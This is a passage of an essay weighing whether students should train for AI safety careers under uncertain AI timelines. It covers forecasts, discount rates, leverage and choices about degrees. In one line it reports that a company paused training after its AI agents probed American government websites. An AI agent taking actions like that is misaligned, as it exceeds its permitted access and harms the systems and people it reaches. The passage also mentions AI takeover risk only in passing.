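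For someone who wants to slow AI down, it may not matter much why students support a freeze. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigners should open with something more concrete. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest and the townspeople had a direct stake in the outcome. Still, Encode also began with a concrete harm and later moved on to catastrophic risk.

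Broader campaigns could backfire politically. Thorsteinson worries that people will come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. In surveys, effective altruists and alignment researchers lean left, as most universities do, so a successful student campaign could put off the conservative politicians whose votes a law may need. He advises students to present the issue as nonpartisan. He also warns that groups with money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, may not lobby at all.

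The worry has some basis. When San Diego State University students marched against their university system's contract with OpenAI in October 2026, they also carried signs attacking Donald Trump, immigration enforcement and the Israeli military's use of AI, according to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026). Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Both legislators behind SB 53 were Democrats, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

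California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was among those who called in 2025 for companies to stop pursuing superintelligence. So the cause isn't yet partisan. A student group can do more to keep it that way by choosing its allies carefully than by staying silent.

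### Research by newcomers

Students can also do research themselves. The reader who told Thorsteinson that inexperienced people have often produced some of the best safety work didn't name any of them. Someone else wrote in more detail that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, and that several highly respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. They added that those researchers had received less mentorship, on average, than newcomers get now.

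The same person conceded that the fast starters generally had a background in machine learning or AI. They were new to safety but not to the techniques, whereas most second-year undergraduates are new to both. The field was also smaller then, and this person thought one researcher among 300 was more useful than one among 1,500. Newcomers today probably find fewer easy questions that nobody has tried.

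These people are almost certainly exceptions, but that doesn't settle how much student research is worth. Suppose 99 students out of 100 produce nothing useful in a year and the remaining one produces as much as ten scientists. The average is still a tenth of a scientist's output, which is the Center's figure for a doctoral student. A funder who supports all 100 gets the exceptional student's work. A student deciding how to spend her summer doesn't know which of the 100 she is, though a supervised project would give her some idea.

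If exceptional work matters most, starting early is only one sensible response. One reader of Jurković's account of college suggested that some people might be right to spend half their time on obscure theory of uncertain relevance, because that could raise their chance of producing something outstanding. Jurković did the opposite when he chose his courses. The better choice depends on how good the student is and how many years she thinks are left.

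Some students leave university to start work sooner. Jurković counts about ten in Boston over three years who dropped out or took leave because of AGI. When friends ask him whether they should, he asks what they would do instead. He encourages those with a full-time job in AI safety to go, but hesitates if they plan to study alone and look for work, since they can do both while enrolled without leaving a gap in their CV.

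### What organisers give up

Running a group takes time that an organiser could spend on research, and the former organiser who replied to Thorsteinson regretted losing that time. A recent computer science graduate in Canada had joined his university's AI club hoping to turn its attention to safety, but most members had already made up their minds and saw machine learning as a useful career skill. He wished he had spent the time on his classes or on promoting PauseAI, as he did in his final year.

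Jurković has no such regrets. He credits his close group of friends with making Boston's student community arguably the most successful in the world, and thinks building such a community is among the most useful things a student can do now.

These are three people judging their own pasts, and it's hard to know what each would have done with the time. An organiser who later becomes a good researcher may compare an evening spent on the club with an evening of her present work, but at nineteen she couldn't have done that work and would have been studying or doing a beginner's project. She might also have learned about the field, or met a future colleague, through the club. A student who is already doing useful research gives up much more by organising. Thorsteinson suggests that such a student organise only what helps her own work, such as a reading group on papers she already planned to read.

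## The case that later work keeps most of its value

A student who trains for eight years gives up some useful work now to do more later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much value the delay removes and how much the training adds. Toby Ord wrote about both in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project and again in 2026.

The 2014 essay is about which kinds of work to do early and which to leave until later. Distant dangers are harder to see clearly, which is a reason to put off direct work on a particular risk until the danger is closer. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway or that she should have worked on regulation. She couldn't have known this in advance, but she would have achieved more by waiting.

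Other work gains from an early start. Course setting, which means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction and turning it if it isn't, saves more wasted effort the sooner it happens. The same goes for self-improvement, which for Ord includes gaining political influence as well as education. Growth brings in money or people who then bring in more. Skills and supporters also stay useful if the danger turns out to be different from what people expected, so a student who learns statistics or gets ten friends to care about catastrophes isn't relying on one theory of how AI will go wrong.

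Ord's last consideration is serial depth. Some tasks have stages that must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. He took this as a reason to begin some deep research early, though he was less sure of it than of the other effects. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. The argument seems to fit education better than research. If the field will need people with ten years' experience in 2036, they have to start this year.

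He concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and more of the following decades on research into specific risks. He allowed some exceptions, because early research could show whether a risk was credible, and a movement with nothing concrete to work on would be hard to keep together. He also warned that a movement that grew too fast might change its values or collapse.

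Ord made this argument in 2014, assuming that decades were left. The median expert in the survey he used gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Ord's own median for transformative AI, a somewhat different threshold, is now 2038. So the expected date has hardly moved in twelve years, but the time left has more than halved. The decade he set aside for investment ended in 2024, and on his schedule the emphasis should now be moving to direct research. The essay therefore supports student programmes less strongly today than it did in 2014, although it still supports training for someone who can't yet do direct work well.

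In 2026 a moderator of the forum where Ord had also posted the essay drew attention to it again, and asked whether people had used the decade well or should have invested more in funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of the community. One reader hesitated to criticise a marked success, but thought the community still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced, and had several times taken people and money away from things that were making it grow. Another wished it had invested in growth as the School for Moral Ambition did, which got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third thought people with short timelines dominated the conversation more than their forecasts justified. These readers leaned towards more investment, but there were only a few of them, and earlier movement building had probably reached them.

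### Planning for a date nobody knows

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought starts from informed people's disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive, and doesn't assume that decades are left. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that extremely capable AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks it is unreasonable to be confident of a narrow range of years, because that requires believing that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right.

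The forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo estimates a 28% chance that AI matches top experts during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. A plan that made sense only for the most likely term would leave out nearly two-thirds of the probability.

Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the risk of being too late leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He used to think there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He had similar doubts about *The Precipice*, his earlier book on existential risk, but many people who work on these risks have since told him it inspired them.

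His other examples are Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. He launched Giving What We Can, a charity, with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined it. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But these examples are all successes, and they leave out the slow projects that failed. The founders in his examples also faced less risk of running out of time than a founder would today.

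The 80% figure is probably too high for a student, who needs more than five years to have an impact. It also depends on the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's, a project that has its impact in January 2033 keeps only 37% of its value. Also, a book can do much of its good within a few years of publication, whereas a researcher needs many years of work to make a long training worthwhile, and transformative AI could cut that work short at any point.

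The book calculation also leaves out neglect, the main basis for the Center for AI Safety's 20% research discount rate. At that rate, a third of the value would remain after five years, compared with four-fifths in the book calculation. The two figures are compatible because they measure different losses from the same delay.

Even a large loss of value may not change the decision. Ord says a five-year project could lose half its expected value to early arrival and still be the right choice if it would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. A doctorate therefore has to add much more if a student would turn down a useful job in AI safety to start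 it than if her alternative is an unrelated job.

Some students worry most about wasting years. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a student who is still picking electives writes that the wrong choice might reduce a person's impact to zero, and that even the right one might. Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before their project produced results. Cotton-Barratt saw the fear of looking silly as an obstacle to preparing for early arrival, but it can also discourage people from preparing for late arrival.

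A more serious objection is that forecasts have mostly gotten shorter. Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. People whose forecasts keep getting shorter should perhaps expect them to shorten again, and plan for that now. But Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later since 2023, so the trend isn't reliable enough to justify planning for a single early date.

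### Dividing the work by career stage

If the danger might come in 2028 or in 2045, somebody should prepare for each, but the same person doesn't have to do both. Cotton-Barratt (2017) made this point in a talk to effective altruists, using four scenarios:

| Time until transformative AI | What he suggested |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 years | Act if you are already in a position to help; a degree followed by a doctorate will take too long |
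| 10 to 25 years | Build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields |
| 25 to 60 years | Lay solid foundations for the important fields, whose present leaders may be retiring by then |
| More than 60 years | Build broad institutions that will help people deal with whatever they face |

He thought leverage probably varies much more from person to person in the first scenario than in the others. A few people might have a lot of influence over imminent AI, while many would have no meaningful way to engage with it. So he advised the community to agree on a portfolio of work across the scenarios, and advised each person to choose a part of it by comparative advantage. In his illustration, Harry, Hermione and Ron have three tasks. Hermione is the best at all of them but can only do one, so the others should take the tasks where they are closest to her in ability.

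Cotton-Barratt's argument fairly naturally implies that young people should prepare for AI arriving later, though Cotton-Barratt didn't say so. An experienced researcher can do useful work on a danger that comes in 2028 or 2040, while most second-year undergraduates can only prepare for the later one. The researcher should therefore work on the earlier danger and leave more of the later one to the undergraduate, even if the researcher would be better at both. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives a related reason for planning around later dates: many people in the field are still junior, and they will be more senior and influential if AI takes longer.

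When Cotton-Barratt gave his talk nine years ago, people already worried that it was too late to start a degree and then a doctorate. Those who took that route anyway have not been too late so far. A student who started a computer science degree in 2017 and went straight on to a doctorate would be finishing about now. That doesn't prove the choice was right, since AI could have moved faster.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* turns the idea into an exercise. It asks the reader to:

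1. write down the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042;
2. make the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date;
3. estimate how much each plan would lower the risk;
4. multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value, and the squiggle means "roughly".) The post is aimed at newcomers who come to believe in short timelines and drop everything for research that might pay off in time, though they lack the skills to contribute much to it. Many of them would do better to prepare for a later date, even one they think less likely.

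Readers objected that if everyone did the exercise and left to do a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the meantime and have less to show the academics it wants to attract. One reader also imagined someone who could do eight times as much good if AI came late, but thought early arrival seven times as likely. Following the exercise, this person would prepare for late arrival and spend years acting on a scenario they didn't expect, which could be hard to keep up.

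The same reader advised people to try research before committing to graduate school, through an internship for example, because a doctorate can be lonely and unproductive. Another pointed out that planning as if the date were certain ignores the value of finding things out. This omission matters especially for students, since a nineteen-year-old knows very little about how good a researcher she will be, and the third step depends on that estimate.

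Several of these readers also thought newcomers underrate what they could do soon, especially through governance and outreach. The split between early and late work is less sharp than the exercise suggests. One campaigner, who gives career advice through PauseAI, keeps meeting people who have ruled out a doctorate, apparently assuming they could do nothing useful until they finished it. The campaigner, who organised effective altruists at Harvard, thinks being a doctoral student can give someone authority, some income and enough free time to do similar organising.

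### Why early arrival might deserve more attention anyway

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on short timelines. He agreed that the distribution of timelines is wide, but he gives a 25% chance that AI research and development is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Disagreement among experts changes his estimates very little.

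Greenblatt's main reason for focusing on early AI arrival is leverage, which comes only partly from neglect. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then. It is more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove, and people tend to think more clearly about things that are close. He adds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well if AI comes early.

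Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post by a writer who signs as tlevin, shows how much leverage can matter. Suppose someone could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes each later year of work, up to the end of 2036, 40% more impactful. To compare these options, tlevin asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Greenblatt has endorsed a rough estimate that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036, and 40% later.

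On these figures the degree is worth taking, because it gives up the 15% before 2029 but increases the 45% between 2029 and 2036 by two-fifths, or 18 points. But tlevin then counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work in the following eight years, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. The shares become 44% before 2029, 24% and 19% in the two periods between 2029 and 2036, and 13% after 2036, so the degree gives up 44 points to gain about 17.

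tlevin warns that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. For this degree it hardly matters. Work before 2029 would only have to be 1.2 times as effective as work in the following eight years to cancel the gain.

The 40% matters much more for students. It implies that someone without a degree can already do about 70% as much as someone with one, which may be reasonable for a graduate entering a policy job but is too high for most second-year undergraduates in technical research. Under tlevin's weights, two years of training would be worthwhile if they slightly more than doubled what such a student could do each year. A doctorate takes longer and would have to add far more. tlevin also notes that a degree is more robust to uncertainty than research aimed at a distant scenario, because researchers have to guess what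 that scenario will look like.

Forethought's research note is more mixed on leverage. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more with fully automated AI research arriving in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a slower transition makes it harder for a handful of people to seize power. So someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 30–50% more in that case. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly could, but funders probably couldn't, because they wouldn't have time to spend large sums well. For work on making the future better in other ways, the note favours focusing on arrival dates more than ten years away. Greenblatt finds this last point the most sympathetic counterargument, though he doesn't currently accept it. The estimates are fragile, and according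 to the note, making them on a different day could have changed the order.

An early date appeals to experienced researchers because they can start immediately, which most students can't. Greenblatt's advice may not be meant for students anyway. He explains in a footnote that by "most people" he means at least most of the available labour weighted by its quality, and students are a small part of that. If senior people followed his advice while students prepared for later, the field would have roughly the portfolio that Cotton-Barratt recommended.

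Delaney agrees that switching from early plans to later ones is easier than the reverse, but makes an exception for community building, which takes consecutive years and can't be rushed at the end. A university that closes its student group in 2027 to concentrate on urgent work can't recover the missing graduates in 2032 if AI arrives later than expected. Loud warnings about early arrival can also do damage. Cotton-Barratt thought it would be a terrible idea to tell everyone that AI was definitely five years away, because people would stop listening if it didn't come.

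### The chance of a slowdown

In a short forum post, JP Addison defended investment in students on different grounds. He borrowed the idea of "playing to your outs" from card games, where a losing player plans around the cards that could still win. One way things could still go well, in his view, is that people slow AI development down. Today's students would then have time for careers, and he thought it would be very useful if a substantial fraction of young workers cared about existential risk.

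Addison's argument is strongest for someone who thinks early arrival is close to hopeless, since work in that case couldn't change the outcome. Greenblatt believes nearly the opposite, that most interventions can do the most in the riskier worlds. Addison's argument also needs a slowdown that is reasonably likely and lasts for years, and it adds nothing for someone whose timelines already include that possibility. If a slowdown is the best hope, the first priority is to bring one about, and students who spend the time training are relying on others to do that.

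AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that they needed to.

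This makes a longer slowdown more believable than it was a year ago, when no leading company had stopped for anything like this. But the pauses that have ended lasted only weeks, and the companies made them to fix particular safety problems. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies at the end of September is voluntary.

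A slowdown long enough to matter to a student would probably require action by governments, including those of the United States and China. Ord thinks they could agree not to build superintelligence once its dangers are plain enough to frighten their leaders. He also thinks people give up too quickly on verifying such agreements. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a way to prove that they were getting rid of bombers, and someone thought of sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but that is still far from a treaty.

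Even a treaty might not give students much time. Suppose transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2030. A five-year halt would delay it until 2035, and the undergraduate who finishes her doctorate in 2034 would have about one year to work on the problem. A ten-year halt would give her about six. She would have less time in either case if companies stockpiled chips during the halt and raced ahead when it ended, a danger Ord acknowledges. He also thinks a long moratorium might become normal and get easier to maintain.

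## How steep the discount should be

An undergraduate who finishes her doctorate in 2034 can use it on transformative AI only if the AI arrives after that. How likely that is depends on the forecast. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Terms end in January, so on this forecast someone ready to work in January 2029 has a 72% chance of starting before transformative AI arrives. The chance falls to 37% for someone ready in January 2033 and 24% for January 2037.

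Forecasters on Metaculus expect a longer wait. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked them when someone would announce such a system. In October 2025 they put a quarter of the probability before mid-October 2028, half before June 2033 and three-quarters before June 2045. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, a student who starts work in January 2029 has a 74% chance of starting before the announcement. The chance is 52% for a start in January 2033 and 43% for January 2037.

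The two forecasts are almost the same for January 2029 but differ more for later dates, so the choice of forecast matters far more to a future doctoral student than to someone about to graduate.

### The years left to work

A person who starts in time may still have only a few months to work. To count the years, suppose that AI arriving this term comes in January 2028, that AI arriving in the next two terms comes halfway through them (January 2031 and January 2035), and that later arrival means January 2047. A professional who starts in January 2027 would have 1, 4, 8 or 20 years. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, her expected working time is:

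0.28 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.13 × 8 + 0.24 × 20 = 7.5 years

The same sum for later starters, and for the Metaculus forecast, gives:

| Ready to work | In time (Kokotajlo) | Expected years | In time (Metaculus) | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% | 10.4 |
| January 2029 | 72% | 5.8 | 74% | 8.7 |
| January 2033 | 37% | 3.6 | 52% | 6.2 |
| January 2037 | 24% | 2.4 | 43% | 4.3 |

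On Kokotajlo's forecast, someone who starts in January 2033 has only a 37% chance of being in time but can expect 48% as many years of work as the professional. Her share of the years is higher than her chance of being in time because the professional also gets little done if the arrival is early.

However, 3.4 of her 3.6 expected years come from the 24% chance that AI arrives after January 2037. If it arrives in the period just before that, she has about two years, enough for a new researcher to finish a project or two. Her case therefore depends almost entirely on late arrival and on the date used to represent it. If that date is January 2042 instead of January 2047, she has 38% of the professional's expected years, and if it is January 2057, she has 61%.

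These figures rest on the assumptions that a year of work is equally valuable whoever does it and whenever AI arrives, and that nobody leaves the field.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo's forecast has moved since Ord used it. He runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that revises its forecasts every few months. One milestone it tracks is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval that ran to 2070. All three assumed that companies would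 go as fast as technically feasible.

After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported in November that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

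They now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. That level of ability is close to the threshold in the forecast Ord used, which gave a 28% chance of reaching it by January 2029.

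Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this. Anthropic redacted the most important data from the METR report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and the doubling is in scores on well-specified tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

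Naam rejects the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. But Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

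The slower forecasts are also older. The median on Anthony's Metaculus question, June 2033, dates from October 2025, before the METR report. Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which Ord cited, also came before that report. On Erdil's forecast, the undergraduate has an even chance of at least ten years of work after her doctorate.

Part of the disagreement is about what has to arrive:

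| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027 (November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
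| General AI system, Metaculus | One system that passes several tests | Median June 2033 (October 2025) |
| Full automation of remote work | AI can do all the work that people do remotely | Erdil's median 2045 (cited by Ord in 2026) |

One of the Metaculus tests is a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to identify the machine, as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* explains. A system could pass this test and still be a mediocre researcher.

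A student needs to know when her kind of work will stop mattering. For technical research, this might be soon after a superhuman AI researcher arrives. For policy work or campaigning, it is closer to what Zvi calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. That point could come later, so a student who wants to influence a law might have somewhat longer than one who wants to write papers.

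### How much early arrival would have to matter

The November forecast reduces the expected working time of students and professionals by similar proportions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI arrives before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures range, and that Kokotajlo's older forecast still holds if it doesn't. A professional who starts in January 2027 now expects about 4.0 years of work instead of 7.5. A student who starts in January 2033 expects 1.8 instead of 3.6. The student's expected working time therefore falls from 48% of the professional's to 45%.

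The student and the professional both lose about half their time. If AI arrives in the middle of 2027, the student contributes nothing and the professional contributes only six months. Shorter timelines strongly favour the professional only if those six months are unusually valuable, which depends on leverage.

A hypothetical funder can either keep one professional in the field from January 2027 or spend the same money on students who together will do three times as much work a year from January 2033. Under Kokotajlo's older forecast, the professional provides 7.5 expected years of work and the students provide the equivalent of 10.9, so funding the students is the better choice if all years count equally.

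Now count work k times as heavily if AI arrives before January 2033. About 1.7 of the professional's expected years fall in those cases, and none of the students' do. The options are equal when:

1.7 × k + 5.8 = 10.9

This gives a k of about 3. If early arrival makes a unit of work more than three times as valuable, the funder should choose the professional. The switching point moves a good deal with the assumptions:

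- If the students would do only twice as much work, the professional is already slightly ahead at equal leverage. This is also what happens if a third of the students leave the field before they start.
- If they would do five times as much, early arrival has to matter about seven times as much.
- With the November forecast and the original threefold advantage, the switching point drops from 3 to about 2.3.
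- With the Metaculus forecast it rises to about 8.

Estimates of leverage fall on both sides of these numbers. Leaving probabilities aside, Cotton-Barratt's 2015 figures imply that work on early arrival is 15 times as valuable in one of his models and three times as valuable in the other. In Forethought's note, preventing a takeover is worth slightly more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Someone who accepts the fifteenfold figure should usually back the professional even on the slow forecast, while someone who thinks the effects roughly cancel should back the students even on the fast one. A funder who refines her timelines may therefore still not know which to choose if she hasn't settled how much early arrival matters.

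The threefold advantage is also an assumption, and the comparison is very sensitive to it. It's meant to cover only work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it doesn't apply to a programme whose students would mostly have entered the field anyway.

### One rate for every year

The Center for AI Safety's 20% research discount rate lowers the value of research by the same proportion each year. A constant rate is convenient, but it describes a deadline correctly only if the danger, as long as it hasn't arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year.

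In Kokotajlo's older forecast, the yearly chance of AI arriving falls over time. If AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the chance is about 15% a year until 2033, about 10% a year from 2033 to 2037, and about 6% a year from 2037 to 2051. Applying 15% a year throughout would leave less than a 2% chance that AI hasn't arrived by 2051, while Kokotajlo gave about 10%. For a student who plans to work for decades, this error would remove most of the estimated value of her later years.

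Under the November forecast, the mistake also runs in the other direction. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, a one-year delay that year reduces the expected value of a student's work about as much as three years of delay at a 20% rate. A student who used 20% would worry far too little about delay in 2027 and probably too much about delay in 2035, if AI hadn't arrived by then.

The constant rate is most wrong for dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from step risks, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligent AI. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are state risks. The paper cites Ord's estimate that all natural risks together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe.

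If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe during the undergraduate's eight years of training is about 1 in 125,000. If her work then protects humanity from asteroids for the next 500 years, the eight-year delay loses 8/500 of the benefit, or 1.6%. A 20% annual discount would remove 83%. Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, which makes it ten times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe in those eight years. The proportion of the benefit lost to delay would still be the same if the risk stayed constant.

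A student who works on asteroids is still partly subject to the deadline, though. An aligned superintelligence could probably deflect asteroids better than she could, and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 should therefore expect most of those 500 years of protection to be unnecessary or useless, whether she starts today or in 2034. Her lag does little harm only if advanced AI is a long way off.

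### Counting the same loss twice

A student who starts in January 2033 might discount her work by the Center's 20% a year for six years, which leaves 26% of its value, and then multiply that by her 37% chance of being in time, which leaves about 10%. Using both discounts can be fair, because the Center justified the 20% mainly by how neglected the field is, which is a separate reason from the risk of being too late.

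But the Center also mentioned shorter timelines as a reason to choose a higher rate. If the student raises the rate to 30% because she expects AI soon, only 12% of the value remains after six years, and multiplying that by 37% leaves about 4%. She has counted the deadline twice, once in the rate and again in the 37%, which mistakenly removes more than half of the remaining value.

Neglect is easier to double-count. Suppose she has already given early arrival three times the weight because few people will have worked on the problem by then. If she also discounts her work by 20% a year because the field is small now, she may be reducing its value twice for the same reason, that the field will grow. Both adjustments can be right, but only if they represent different effects. For example, the extra weight could represent diminishing returns, and the annual rate could represent early researchers'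 influence on what later ones study.

It is safer to start with the probabilities and the years of work, then add one adjustment for leverage and say what it covers.

### When another year of study pays off

Suppose a student could start useful work today, and call the value of her whole career V. If she studies for a year first, everything she does comes a year later and is worth 0.8 times as much. If the year also raises all her later output by a fraction g, her career is worth 0.8 × (1 + g) × V. This is more than V only if:

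1 + g > 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

At a 20% discount rate, a year of study is worthwhile only if it makes a student more than 25% more productive for the rest of her career. This requirement compounds, so two years of study must raise her productivity by 56%, four years must raise it by 144%, and five years must roughly triple it.

The rule assumes that she produces nothing while studying, that the benefit is permanent, that she is equally likely to stay in the field either way, and that her career is long enough that losing a year at the end doesn't matter. It also assumes that she could start today.

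Relaxing the first assumption makes the case for studying much stronger. If a student still does some research and produces a share s of what she would have produced in a full-time job that year, studying has to raise her later output by only (1 − s)/4. If she produces half as much as she would have in the job, the required improvement falls from 25% to 12.5%.

A fixed deadline gives a different rule. If she has T years left, a year of study leaves her T − 1 years to work, so it has to raise her output by more than 1/(T − 1):

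| Years left | Gain needed from one year of study |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 40 | 3% |

At a 20% discount rate, the next year of study therefore has to add as much to her output as it would if she were certain to have exactly five years left. Most people's forecasts cover a much wider range. On the older Kokotajlo forecast, waiting from January 2027 until January 2029 reduces the expected years of work from 7.5 to 5.8, so two years of study have to add about 30%, compared with 56% at the 20% discount rate. Four more years of training after that would have to add about 60%, compared with 144%. A good doctorate could plausibly add 60% for someone going into research. It is much less clear that it could add 144% to the output of someone who already has a job offer in the field.

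The difference between 60% and 144% comes from neglect and the constant rate, so someone who rejects the Center's reasons for 20% should use 60%. Someone who thinks early arrival has much more leverage needs a figure above 60%, because the work she gives up would be worth more than an average year's work.

### Choosing courses and leaving college

Jurković applied something like the deadline rule to single courses at Harvard. Suppose a hard course takes 200 hours and a working year has 2,000. The course uses 2% of the remaining working time if five years are left, and 0.25% if 40 years are left. With five years left, it is worth taking only if it saves the student about one working week a year.

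Some courses easily meet the 2% requirement. Jurković thought linear algebra and introductory statistics were obviously useful, but not operating systems. His regret about skipping advanced statistics also makes sense under this requirement, since his work often needs it. Even with very little time left, a course that someone uses every week is worth the time, unlike an operating systems course that she never uses again.

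His choice of major affected more hours. He ruled out computer science and statistics because both had several time-consuming requirements that didn't seem relevant to AI safety. He estimates that designing his own degree freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. If that means 300 hours, he gained the equivalent of 3% of the working hours in a five-year career. Designing his own degree would have been a bad choice if an employer had cared much about its name. He says that at another university he might have chosen applied mathematics, partly because it looks good on a CV.

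His question to friends who are thinking of leaving, "Drop out to do what?", tests the assumption that the student could start useful work today. If a second-year student with two years left has a full-time offer in AI safety, then at a 20% rate, finishing the degree first would have to raise her later output by 56% to be worthwhile. Few degrees would do that for someone an employer already wants. A student with no offer, who would leave to study alone and send out applications, gives up almost no useful work by staying. Even a small benefit from the degree justifies finishing it, since he can apply for the same jobs while enrolled.

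Immigration rules can determine whether a student should leave university early. Jurković thinks he would probably have left by his third year if he hadn't been an international student who needed the degree to stay in the United States. Leaving early would have reduced his later output, perhaps to nothing in the jobs he wanted.

A leave of absence is often better than finishing a degree or dropping out. It lets a student take a job now and return if AI comes late or the job goes badly. Zvi similarly says that any plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows or has no fallback if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

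### One student and three timelines

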